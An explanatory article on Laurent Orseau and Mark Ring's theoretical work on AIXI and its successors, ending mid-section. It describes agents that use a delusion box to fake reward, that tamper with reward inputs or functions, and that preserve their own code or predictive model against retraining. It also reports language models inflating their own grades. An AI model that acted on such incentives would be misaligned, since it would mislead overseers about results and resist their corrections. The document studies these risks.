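# Laurent Orseau's Influence on Research into Wireheading, Reward Tampering and Embedded Agency

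## AIXI and the assumption Orseau and Ring removed

Laurent Orseau is a computer scientist who works on the theory of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines at least as intelligent as people. In 2011 and 2012 he and Mark Ring published a series of papers about how the theory's best-known model of an intelligent agent differs from a real machine. The agent in the model is outside the world, taking in information and sending out actions. A real machine would be inside the world, where people, accidents and the machine itself could alter its sensors, code and hardware. Orseau and Ring moved the idealised agent into the world a step at a time and worked out how its behaviour would change. AI safety researchers now study the same problems under the names wireheading (an agent getting high reward by seizing the reward signal instead of doing the task), reward tampering (an agent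 improperly influencing the process that produces its reward) and embedded agency (an agent being a physical part of the environment it acts on).

Orseau received his doctorate in 2007 and became an associate professor at AgroParisTech in Paris the same year, according to Muehlhauser's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Ring worked at IDSIA, the Swiss AI institute where Marcus Hutter had earlier developed AIXI, the model that Orseau and Ring set out to change. Their two papers for the 2011 AGI conference, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* and *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, won the Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize. In 2012 they shared the Kurzweil Award for Best AGI Idea with a team from IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute, that had worked on attention mechanisms.

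### The loop and the formula

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines an agent as a system that interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an ordinary observation and a number called the reward. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over a lifetime of *m* cycles. Hutter has the environment supply the reward because he expects that people will one day be the agent's environment and will want to dictate what counts as good. A person with a reward button and the button itself are therefore both part of the agent's environment.

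If the agent knew exactly how its environment worked, choosing well would be a matter of search. With finitely many actions, percepts and cycles, there are finitely many ways to behave, and the agent could compare them all. Hutter calls this case unremarkable. The hard case is an unknown environment, and for that he borrowed from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which predicts a sequence by considering every program that could have produced it. The result is AIXI. Writing $a_i$ for the action in cycle $i$, $e_i$ for the percept and $r_i$ for the reward inside that percept, AIXI's choice in cycle $k$ is

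$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \big[\, r_k + \cdots + r_m \,\big] \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program $q$ that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ as input, prints exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$. Each such program is a hypothesis about the environment, weighted by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. A 10-bit program contributes about a thousandth and a 20-bit program about a millionth. The weight is the chance that tosses of a fair coin would spell out that program. These weights are the prior, and they express Occam's razor numerically by giving shorter programs more weight. AIXI learns only by dropping programs from the sum when they disagree with what it has already seen.

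The square bracket contains the remaining reward in one possible future. The sums over percepts take a weighted average of that reward over the futures that might follow an action. Each cycle has its own maximum over actions because the agent plans to choose well later too. Each later maximum is inside the sums for earlier percepts, so a later action can depend on what the agent has seen by then. AIXI computes a branching plan, carries out only the first step, and then computes again.

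For example, suppose an agent faces a machine with two buttons, A and B, and only two programs still fit what it has observed. Under the first, which is 3 bits long, A always gives a reward of 0.6 and B gives nothing. Under the second, which is 5 bits long, A gives 0.6 and B gives 1. (Real programs would be much longer, but only the difference in length affects the odds.) The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the agent gives the first program a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. With one cycle left, the expected reward is 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, so the agent presses A.

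With ten cycles left, the agent presses B, without needing a separate instruction to explore. Pressing A every time yields a total reward of 6. Pressing B once shows which program is true. With probability 0.2, the agent receives 1 in each of the ten cycles, and with probability 0.8, it receives nothing in the first cycle and 0.6 in each of the other nine. The expected total is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5.4 = 6.32. If B gives no reward, the second program's prediction was false, so its weight drops to zero and the agent presses A for the rest of its life.

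If the second program is 8 bits long instead of 5, the odds against it rise to 32 to 1, trying B first is worth only about 5.54, and the agent presses A all ten times. Both programs predict a reward of 0.6 from A, so nothing the agent sees will shift the odds, even if B would have given a reward of 1. Hutter argues in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that AIXI is complete where Bayesian statistics leaves the choice of prior open. But a program's length depends on the machine that runs it, and Hutter allows any reasonable machine, so the choice of machine can change what the agent does.

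No computer can run AIXI, because it is uncomputable. Hutter constructed a reduced version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to length *l* and running time *t*, but its computing time is still of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. Theorists mostly use AIXI as a limiting case. As Ring and Orseau point out, only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, and this guarantee is useful for reasoning about the most that lesser agents could do.

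### One template, four agents

AIXI pursues reward and nothing else. Ring and Orseau wanted to compare it with agents that pursue other things, so they replaced the reward with a slot that any utility function could fill. An agent built like AIXI but with any utility function in that slot is a universal agent. With $h$ for the history of actions and observations so far and $|h|$ for its length, the agent takes the action with the highest value, where

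$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\, u(h) + \max_{a} v_t(ha)$$

The first line defines the value of taking action $a$ after history $h$ as the average value of the possible continuations, each weighted by the probability $\rho$ of the observation that leads to it. The second line adds the utility $u$ of the present history to the value of the best next action. The horizon function $w$ sets how much weight the agent gives, at the present time $t$, to utility at a given future step. In AIXI, $\rho$ comes from the program-length prior and $u$ is the reward.

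The reinforcement-learning agent is the same kind of agent as AIXI. Its observations include a reward between 0 and 1, its utility is the latest reward, and its horizon function is 1 for a fixed number of steps ahead and 0 after that. The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 at the step when its observations satisfy some goal, which can happen only once, and 0 at every other step. Its horizon function, $2^{t-k}$ for a step $k$, halves the value of reaching the goal with each step of delay, so the agent prefers to reach it sooner.

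The utilities of the other two agents depend on information in opposite ways. The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, for instance by Solomonoff's method, and it has the same horizon as the reinforcement-learning agent. The knowledge-seeking agent has the utility $u(h) = -\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the programs that still fit the history. It maximizes this utility by ruling out as much of that weight as possible. Its horizon function counts only one future step, so how much the agent knows before that step doesn't affect its choices.

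The 3-bit and 5-bit version of the two-button machine shows how the four agents differ. A goal-seeking agent whose goal is to see a reward of 1 presses B, because A can never produce one. The prediction-seeking agent presses A, because it can predict A's reward of 0.6 with certainty, while B carries a one-in-five risk of a prediction error. A knowledge-seeking agent that looks one step ahead presses B regardless of the reward B gives, because pressing A leaves the total weight at 5/32, while pressing B cuts it to 4/32 or 1/32. The reinforcement-learning agent presses B if its horizon is longer than six cycles and A if it is shorter.

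For each of the four agents, Ring and Orseau also defined an informed version that knows the true environment from the start. They expected every learning agent to eventually behave like its informed version but did not prove this, and several of their later arguments concern only the informed versions.

All four utility functions take the agent's history as input, meaning everything it has sensed and done. None of them refers directly to the state of the world.

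### What makes AIXI dualistic

Hutter modelled the agent and the environment as two separate machines joined by a pair of tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape and the environment writes percepts on the other. Each machine also has its own work tape for calculations. The two work tapes are "mutually inaccessible", so the environment can influence the agent's thinking only by sending it percepts.

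Orseau calls this arrangement dualist, after the philosophical view that the mind is separate from the physical world. In his interview with Muehlhauser, he said the traditional framework is dualist because it puts the process that chooses the agent's actions outside the environment, whereas any intelligent program people write will be part of the world and computed by it. Hutter describes AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, but he means only that the two exchange signals.

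One of several assumptions here is that AIXI's code cannot change. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. They repeat a common comparison of AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating the player.

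Another assumption is that the agent's thinking uses none of the environment's time or resources. The environment waits however long the agent takes to compute. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) describes the traditional agent as immortal, with resources independent of its environment's, and adds that an actual machine built to AIXI's specification would compute forever and never act.

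AIXI is also missing from its own hypotheses. These are environments that a program can compute, and Wyeth and Hutter observe that AIXI is harder to compute than any of them. So although AIXI can learn a great deal about its surroundings, none of its hypotheses correctly describes a world that contains a working AIXI.

Orseau told Muehlhauser that even a dualistic agent can predict that a falling anvil will "kill" it, in a sense, if its designers count its body as part of the environment, because it can predict that the anvil will smash its sensors and limbs and that no more reward will arrive. He considered the traditional framework quite safe as long as one can treat the robot's brain as unbreakable, ageless and immune to drugs, heat and magnetic fields. Without those guarantees, the agent may end up computing something other than what it assumed it would compute when it made its plans.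 He thought software was especially vulnerable, because source code is easier to tamper with than a human brain.

Orseau and Ring relaxed the separation between agent and environment in three ways. They gave the agent a device, the delusion box, that let it rewrite its observations before receiving them. They put the agent's code inside the environment, which could at first only read the code and later also overwrite it. Finally, they had the environment carry out the agent's computation, a setting they named space-time embedded intelligence.

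### Precursors

The idea that an animal might prefer its reward signal to everything the signal represents comes from neuroscience. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner published an experiment in which a rat could push a bar to send current through a wire into the reward centre of its brain. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls their paper the original wireheading paper. He finds the analogy between the rat and Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent precise, but the analogy with their other agents looser because those agents have no reward signal.

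Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, applied the thought to AIXI in *Technical definitions of FAI*, a message to the SL4 mailing list on 21 January 2005 (Yudkowsky, 2005). He was discussing how one might prove that a self-improving AI would stay safe, and used AIXI to show that such a proof could succeed and still be worthless. Someone might prove that a self-improving, buildable version of AIXI will always maximise its "reward channel". The theorem would still hold if the machine redefined the channel as an internal counter instead of the big green button its makers had in mind. Even if everything worked as Hutter had specified, AIXI would reshape everything within its reach to keep the channel at its maximum, with no regard for anything else, including human lives.

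The LessWrong wiki (2013) credits Yudkowsky with anticipating the delusion box, which seems fair on the central point. But his argument is a few sentences long, and he derives nothing from AIXI's equations. Hutter offered another informal view in his book on AIXI, from about the same time. He raised the possibility that the agent would hack its own reward feedback, and guessed that it would probably resist where reward serves survival, much as most people stay away from hard drugs.

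Jürgen Schmidhuber, also of IDSIA, had already addressed changes to an agent's code with the Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. Before the program makes a rewrite, its proof searcher must prove that the rewrite is useful, as judged by a formal utility function that reflects expected reward and computing time (Schmidhuber 2005). Orseau liked the design but told Muehlhauser that it lacked a sufficiently formal definition and that its search for proofs would be hopelessly slow. The design also covers only changes that the machine makes to itself. According to Orseau and Ring, neither AIXI nor the Gödel machine can predict, even in principle, that someone else will alter its source code, though a special protocol could let outsiders submit new code along with a proof of its worth.

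Stuart Russell's 1995 work on bounded optimality partly anticipated Orseau and Ring's treatment of computation. It judges an agent by what it can achieve on a given computer in limited time, but the agent still runs apart from its environment. Orseau said in the interview that abandoning this dualism had been "an obvious thing to do", since people who work with robots know that the world is not built that way. He added that, as far as he and Ring could tell, nobody had done it.

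## Agents that can alter their own inputs: from the delusion box to reward-input tampering

AIXI has to accept whatever percepts its environment sends, but Ring and Orseau thought that a machine in the real world would control much of its immediate surroundings, including its sensors and the hardware that delivers its reward. They modelled this control with the delusion box, which stands for any means of rewriting the agent's observations. At this stage nothing could change the agent's code, so the agent could corrupt its observations but not its reasoning.

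### How the delusion box works

The box sits between the agent and the rest of the world, which Ring and Orseau call the inner environment. Each action has two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$. The part $a^e_t$ goes to the inner environment, which answers with an observation $o^e_t$. The part $d_t$ is a program for the box. The box runs this program on the inner environment's observation, and the agent receives the result:

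$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The program initially passes every observation through unchanged. The agent can replace it with any other function, such as one that ignores its input and always returns a reward of 1. The inner environment cannot read the program.

The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts. It has to discover the box like anything else in its environment, and $P(DB)$ is the probability it assigns to the box's existence. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to make this probability as high as their arguments need. This is a substantial assumption because AIXI explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward, as in the two-button machine example. With an unlucky prior, it might never find the box.

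### Three agents that use the box and one that abstains

Statement 1 is that the reinforcement-learning agent will use the box. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward per cycle that the agent expects without it. If the agent programs the box to return a reward of 1, it can expect at least $P(DB)$ per cycle, even if it gets nothing when there is no box. If it works honestly, it can expect at most $P(DB)\,\bar r + (1 - P(DB))$, which generously allows it a perfect reward in every world without a box. Using the box is certainly better once

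$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

An agent that averages a reward of 0.5 by honest work will therefore switch to the box by the time it is 67% sure the box works, and one that averages 0.9 will switch by the time it is 91% sure. The threshold is below 100% for any agent whose honest reward is below the maximum, so enough evidence will make any such agent switch. Ring and Orseau add that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would not prevent this, because the box is useful according to the agent's own utility function.

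Statement 2 concerns the goal-seeking agent, which uses the box to save time because each step of delay halves its utility. Suppose that a string of 10 fake observations would satisfy its goal and that actually reaching the goal takes 15 actions. Faking the goal is worth at least $P(DB) \times 2^{-10}$ and actually reaching it is worth at most $2^{-15}$, so the agent will fake it once $P(DB)$ exceeds $2^{10-15}$, or 1/32. If actually reaching the goal also took 10 actions, the threshold would be 1, and the argument would not show that the agent has a reason to fake it.

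According to Statement 3, the prediction-seeking agent will use the box too, because it can program the box to output something trivial and then never make another mistake. A good predictor makes roughly $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ errors before it has learned environment $q$, where $\rho(q)$ is the prior weight of $q$. The environments that contain a delusion box together have more prior weight than the true environment alone, so the agent needs fewer errors to become confident that a box exists than to learn how its whole world works. If those environments held a thousandth of the prior weight, about ten errors would be enough.

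The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from this, because any environment with a delusion box could have produced an observation that the agent wrote itself. Faked observations therefore cannot reduce the remaining weight below the combined weight of all those environments, while real observations can reduce it towards the weight of the true environment alone. Ring and Orseau therefore claim in Statement 4 that this agent will not consistently use the box, though they argue this only for the informed version.

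They concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for an AGI. They called their reasoning "arguments" rather than proofs, and it has gaps. The largest is the assumption that the agent will find the box. But the inequality behind Statement 1 is simple and hard to dispute once the agent is nearly certain that the box exists.

The reinforcement-learning agent can use the box to overwrite its reward and leave the rest of its observation alone, so it still sees the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they no longer see it. Ring and Orseau thought this made the latter two agents the closer parallel to human drug users.

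### Hibbard's utility from a model of the world

Replacing every goal with curiosity is no help to people who want a machine to do something in particular. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, objected that knowledge-seeking agents are too specialised and looked for a remedy that would suit many kinds of agent. He proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, choosing the program $q_0$ that best combines simplicity with fit to the evidence. It then calculates utility from what the model implies about the state of the world:

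$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

Here $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states, including things the agent has never observed. Hibbard took the idea from introspection. He cared whether his dogs were happy and judged that they were, although they were out of sight in the kitchen.

Hibbard tested it on a world with three on-off variables that usually run through a cycle of seven states, with a 1% chance at each step of breaking the pattern. The agent sees two of the variables and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the hidden third. It can also overwrite the two values it sees, which gives it a small delusion box. Hibbard proved that an agent with the correct model will leave the box alone, because fake values would make it less sure of the hidden variable, so it would guess wrong more often.

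This is consistent with Ring and Orseau's argument. Utility in Hibbard's scheme still depends on the agent's history, but that history includes actions as well as observations. An agent that has just programmed its own delusion box can therefore infer that its next observations aren't evidence about the world. The utility functions that led Ring and Orseau's agents to use the box don't correct for this.

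Hibbard's proof depends on the 1% of randomness. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the rules could calculate the hidden variable without observing it, and would no longer place extra value on unaltered observations. His scheme is also hard to use, because designers must describe what they want before the agent has a model to describe it in. If the utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy, the agent must find matches for both "John Smith" and "healthy" in its learned model, and it fails if it can't. Hibbard gave examples but no general theorem.

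### Reward as evidence

An advantage of using reward is that nobody has to write down the goal in advance. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) tried to keep this advantage while removing the agent's incentive to tamper with its reward. In their model, a person or program judges the state of the world $s$ by a true utility function and sends a matching reward. The reward passes through a delusion function, which they took from Ring and Orseau, before it reaches the agent. The agent doesn't know the true utility function and treats the reward as evidence about it.

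Everitt and Hutter showed that treating reward as evidence about what is valuable does not by itself change how an agent values its actions. The agent still values every action exactly as an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent does, because it can rig the evidence. Suppose a chess-playing agent assigns probability 2/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth −1 and 1/3 to the hypothesis that it is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both hypotheses. The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report a reward of 1. This report fits only the hypothesis that losing is worth 1, so the agent becomes certain of that hypothesis and values the loss at 1.

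Their remedy is a constraint on actions. Write $B(r \mid s)$ for the probability that the agent will see reward $r$ in state $s$, and $C(r \mid s)$ for the probability, given its present beliefs about the true utility function, that $s$ deserves $r$. The agent may take an action $a$ only if, for every reward $r$,

$$B(s \mid a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

In other words, in every state the action might lead to, the rewards the agent expects to see must match the rewards it thinks the state deserves. Rigging the chess sensor breaks this rule, because the agent is sure of seeing a 1 but thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that the position deserves it. Under the constraint, an action's value reduces to the expected utility of the resulting state, given the agent's current beliefs, and the reward signal no longer appears in the formula. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3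 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. Designers don't need to list the actions that count as cheating.

Everitt and Hutter also built a toy model with 20 states, combining five situations with four sensor settings. The ordinary agent always chose the setting that reported the maximum reward of 3. For most parameter values, the constrained agent could choose only settings that left its sensors undistorted. But the theory covers a single action followed by a single reward, and it requires $B$ and $C$ to agree wherever the sensors are undistorted. It was an open question how to guarantee that agreement in a realistic agent.

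A year later Orseau, by then at the AI company DeepMind, returned to the subject as a co-author of *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). The paper is about agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one for any reason, including software bugs, faulty sensors and wireheading. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

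Their first result is an impossibility theorem. If any true reward function and any pattern of corruption are possible, then every world has a counterpart in which good states are bad and the corruption hides the difference. The agent sees the same rewards in both worlds, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Therefore, no strategy can have a worst-case loss less than half that of the worst strategy. The robot, for example, cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes.

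A second theorem shows that, in some problems, an agent that uses reward purely as evidence does as badly as one that simply maximises it, even when only a few states are corrupt and good states are plentiful. With 100 states that might be corrupt, both agents can lose up to 0.99 of a possible 1 per step. Neither can learn which states are corrupt. The 2016 constraint avoids this difficulty only because it assumes that the agent's two sets of beliefs already agree wherever the sensors are accurate.

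In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so nothing contradicts a state that inflates its own reward. Decoupled feedback can solve this problem by letting the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is good. If at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it can check each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states, which is enough for the correct reports to outnumber the false ones.

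Where such checks are unavailable, Everitt and colleagues suggested quantilisation, an idea from Jessica Taylor in which the agent picks a random state whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of the state with the highest observed reward. They compared this with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, on a small grid in *AIXIjs* (2017), a JavaScript implementation of AIXI and related agents. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, while between one and four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. After a million steps with four goal tiles, Q-learning had an average observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.009. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 had an observed reward of 0.915 and a true reward of 0.765. With one goal tile, the same agent's true reward fell to 0.049, and lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised it to 0.378. Randomising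 works when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, but its results varied widely from run to run.

Here, corruption is a fixed property of certain states, so the agent can enter a corrupt state, such as the shower, but cannot create one. The 2017 paper listed an agent that builds a delusion box around itself as a question for future work.

### Reward-input tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021; first posted in 2019) considers an agent that causes the corruption itself. It divides reward tampering into two problems. In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the implemented reward function, for instance by editing its source code. In reward-input tampering, the agent falsifies the information that the function receives, as when a self-driving car stops driving after finding a bug that makes its GPS show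 it at the destination. The paper calls this second problem "RF-input tampering" and says explicitly that it is Ring and Orseau's delusion box problem under a new name.

Its main tool is a new one, the causal influence diagram. In this graph, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, and arrows show what can influence what. An agent can have an incentive to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. A diagram can rule out this incentive for tampering but cannot establish it, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible.

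The paper illustrates the problem with a grid on which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees only four nearby tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds that appear in the agent's latest view of the goal area. One special tile adds a fake diamond to the view each time the agent visits it, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. A fifth visit clears all the fakes. The agent gets the most reward by collecting four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

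In the diagram, a path runs from the agent's action to how the world appears on camera, then to the observation and then to the reward. Claim 6 follows from this path and says a standard reinforcement-learning agent may have an incentive to tamper with its inputs. This claim is weaker than Statement 1, which says the agent will tamper with them, but it needs no assumption about how the agent reasons.

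The agent on the grid also loses information when it cheats, because it shares its observations with the reward function and each fake diamond covers part of its view. Everitt and colleagues credit Ring and Orseau with the point that such an agent has some reason to keep its observations accurate, since it needs them to choose its later actions. If the reward function had a separate camera, the agent would lose that reason and could fool the camera while keeping its own view clear. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent was already close to this situation, because it could fake its reward and keep the rest of its observation intact.

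Claim 7 is that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, provided the function can use the full history of actions and observations. Such a function could reward the agent only for following that policy. On the grid, the policy is to move one step up, move one step right and then stop. But designers who knew the right steps could program them directly, so the claim proves that a solution exists without providing a useful one.

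Claims 8 and 9 develop Hibbard's proposal, which the paper recasts as a reward function that takes the agent's beliefs as its input. The way an agent encodes its beliefs can change during training. An agent might express 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and after further training express the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still used the old encoding would reward the opposite behaviour. According to Claim 8, an agent that takes such changes into account when it plans may have an incentive to preserve its predictive model, the part that forms its beliefs. This could bring it into conflict with anyone who wanted to train the model further. According to Claim 9, an agent that plans as if its present model will guide all its later actions has no incentive to influence the model. Both claims assume that the reward function stays fixed and that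 the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

Claim 9 solves reward-input tampering only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done. The grid meets the second condition because a fifth fake clears the lens, so a model that predicts future observations has to keep track of the real diamonds. The first condition is harder to guarantee, since the agent might still find beliefs that the reward function misinterprets.

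### Experiments

Most software simulations put the reward out of the agent's reach, so researchers who want to study tampering have to make it possible. *REALab* (2020), a platform based on the 2017 model of corrupt reward, makes the feedback a physical object in the simulated world. In the version that *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) describes, the distance between two blocks stores the feedback value. Knocking one block corrupts the feedback for the next step, and knocking the other corrupts all later feedback. The platform's designers acknowledge that the blocks have less to do with the agent's task than people would in real life, which makes tampering less likely in the simulation.

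A language model that grades its own work can have a simpler delusion box. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) cite Ring and Orseau and begin by showing that if an action that guarantees the maximum observed reward is always available, and honest work always yields less, the best policy is to take that action every time. This is in effect Ring and Orseau's Statement 1 for an agent that is certain of the box.

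They then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence news summaries. Some models received their own grade as their reward. Others also graded themselves, but their reward came from an outside measure of quality. On summaries, the Llama model that set its own reward soon gave itself about 0.95 on average, while its measured quality was about 0.05. A control model that was rewarded by outside scores and didn't grade itself reached a quality of about 0.20.

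The models' self-grades on summaries exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by 0.55 when it was not, so more than half of the inflation was overconfidence and the rest came from control over the reward. Unlike Ring and Orseau's agents, these models did not have to discover a delusion box or plan to use it, because the experimenters made the grade part of every answer and training reinforced whichever grades earned the most reward.

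## Agents whose code can be changed: from self-modification to reward-function tampering

The delusion box leaves an agent's code unchanged, but in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, Orseau and Ring let the agent rewrite its own program and let the environment read it. The paper opened the 2011 conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Schmidhuber, Kristinn Thórisson and Moshe Looks.

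They divided the agent into a program and an executor. The program is a text of limited length that exists in the world, so it can change. The executor is a fictional device outside the world that runs the program instantly, however much computation it requires. At each step, the program outputs an action $a$ and the program $c$ that the executor will run next. An agent that prefers not to change outputs a copy of its current program.

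AIXI plans on the assumption that it will make all its later choices itself. A self-modifying agent can't assume this, so its initial program values each pair of action and successor by asking what the successor would do:

$$v_t(h, \langle a, c\rangle) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\,\big[\, w(t,|h'|)\,u(h') + v_t(h', c(h')) \,\big], \qquad h' = hao$$

The term $c(h')$ is the choice the new program would make after the next observation. The agent scores that choice with its present utility function $u$, beliefs $\rho$ and horizon $w$, so it gives a low value to a new program that would act badly by those standards. Orseau and Ring concluded that such an agent will not make itself worse. It may never need to change, because it can simulate a better program and copy that program's actions.

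This conclusion holds when only the agent can access its code. If the environment can also read the code, the agent's reward can depend on that code as well as on the agent's actions.

### The Simpleton Gambit

In Orseau and Ring's Simpleton Gambit, a trusted, Nobel Prize-winning scientist offers you an operation. It will make you happy forever, all-knowing or immortal, but it will also leave you as intelligent as a stone, and there is a small chance that it will go wrong. In the formal version, the agent must replace itself with a program that always takes the same action.

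The reinforcement-learning agent accepts once it is confident enough that the offer is genuine. The argument and the threshold are the same as for the delusion box, except that the agent's average reward after refusing replaces its reward for honest work. An agent can try the box for one step and then switch it off, but it can accept the gambit only once, so it has to become confident without a trial. Orseau and Ring assume that it can.

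The goal-seeking agent accepts self-modification for some goals. If its environment lets it reach the goal only by modifying itself, its other attempts fail, and it discards the hypotheses under which they would have worked. It accepts when the probability that it must modify itself passes one half. The knowledge-seeking agent, the only one that resisted the delusion box, accepts if the environment will show complex observations only to a simpleton. Once it has learned almost everything it can in its present form, it gives up its intelligence because no other option offers much new information.

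Orseau and Ring could not settle whether the prediction-seeking agent would accept the offer to become a simpleton. Its informed version accepts if simpletons get an easily predictable world. The learning version may already predict well by the time it knows enough to trust the offer, in which case it has little to gain.

They also introduced a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its code is the original and 0 otherwise. This agent would refuse the gambit, because it values only its original code, which it would have to give up.

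The gambit also exposed a flaw in the usual standard of optimality, which compares a learning agent's choices with those of its informed version after the same history. A learner could meet this standard by becoming a simpleton on its first step, because the informed agent, sharing that history, would also be a simpleton and would always agree with it from then on. Orseau and Ring informally proposed counting every mistake an agent makes after changing itself, measured against an agent that did not change. By this standard, no reinforcement learner is optimal in every environment. One that always refuses the offer does badly where it is genuine, and one that ever accepts may be stuck with no reward where it is a trick. Orseau and Ring found no replacement standard that satisfied them. LessWrong's wiki entry *Simpleton Gambit* includes the warning about mistakenly accepting the offer.

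### Mortality and the survival agent

In their companion paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment write the agent's code as well as read it, and they restored the delusion box. The agent proposes its next program, but the environment determines which program runs. They called such an agent mortal because the environment can replace its code with a program that no longer pursues its utility.

Statement 5 is that the survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. In Ring and Orseau's example, the environment deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, and then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it will not find out if the danger later disappears.

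According to Statement 6, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can be equivalent to the survival agent. The argument covers a special case in which the code can be only the original program or a simpleton that makes the box output zero. The box can also fake the reward while still showing the agent all information from the inner environment, including the true reward. An informed agent running the original program sets its reward to 1 at every step, so its reward is 1 when its code is intact and 0 when it is not. This is the survival agent's utility function, and the two agents have the same horizon, so they behave identically.

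Ring and Orseau thought that real reinforcement learners could behave this way "under reasonable circumstances", and that learning agents would come to resemble the informed ones. But Statement 6 depends largely on the restriction to two programs. If the code could also become a third program that only held the reward at 1, an agent in a safe environment would lose nothing by turning into that program, so it would have no reason to preserve its original code. The more general conclusion is weaker than Statement 6. An agent that has secured the maximum reward has a reason to protect whatever keeps the reward there, which may or may not be the agent itself.

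The goal-seeking agent has to replace its observations to fake reaching its goal, which stops it from watching for threats to its survival. It might make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating before it uses the delusion box. If the real goal is less dangerous to pursue, it might not use the box at all. The prediction-seeking agent has a similar problem, because it needs information to survive but risks a prediction error whenever it observes a complex world.

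Statement 7 is that the informed knowledge-seeking agent does not reduce to a survival agent. Ring and Orseau argued this using a simpler, related agent that scores 1 whenever an observation surprises it. This agent has to protect its code, because they assume that a simpleton would receive only predictable input. It also has to keep investigating the world, because intact code alone doesn't produce surprises. The threat of death makes the agent more timid but doesn't change its goal.

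### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Orseau and Ring's self-modifying agents judge the future by their present utility functions because their initial program makes them do so. Everitt, Filan and colleagues examined other designs in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They wanted to formalise Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions share them.

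In their model, an action can include a new policy, much as in Orseau and Ring's, or a new utility function. Writing $u_t$ for the utility function at time $t$, $h_k$ for the history up to step $k$ and $\gamma$ for a discount factor below 1, they defined three ways to value an action:

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{t}(h_k)\Big]$$

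$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{t}(h_k)\Big]$$

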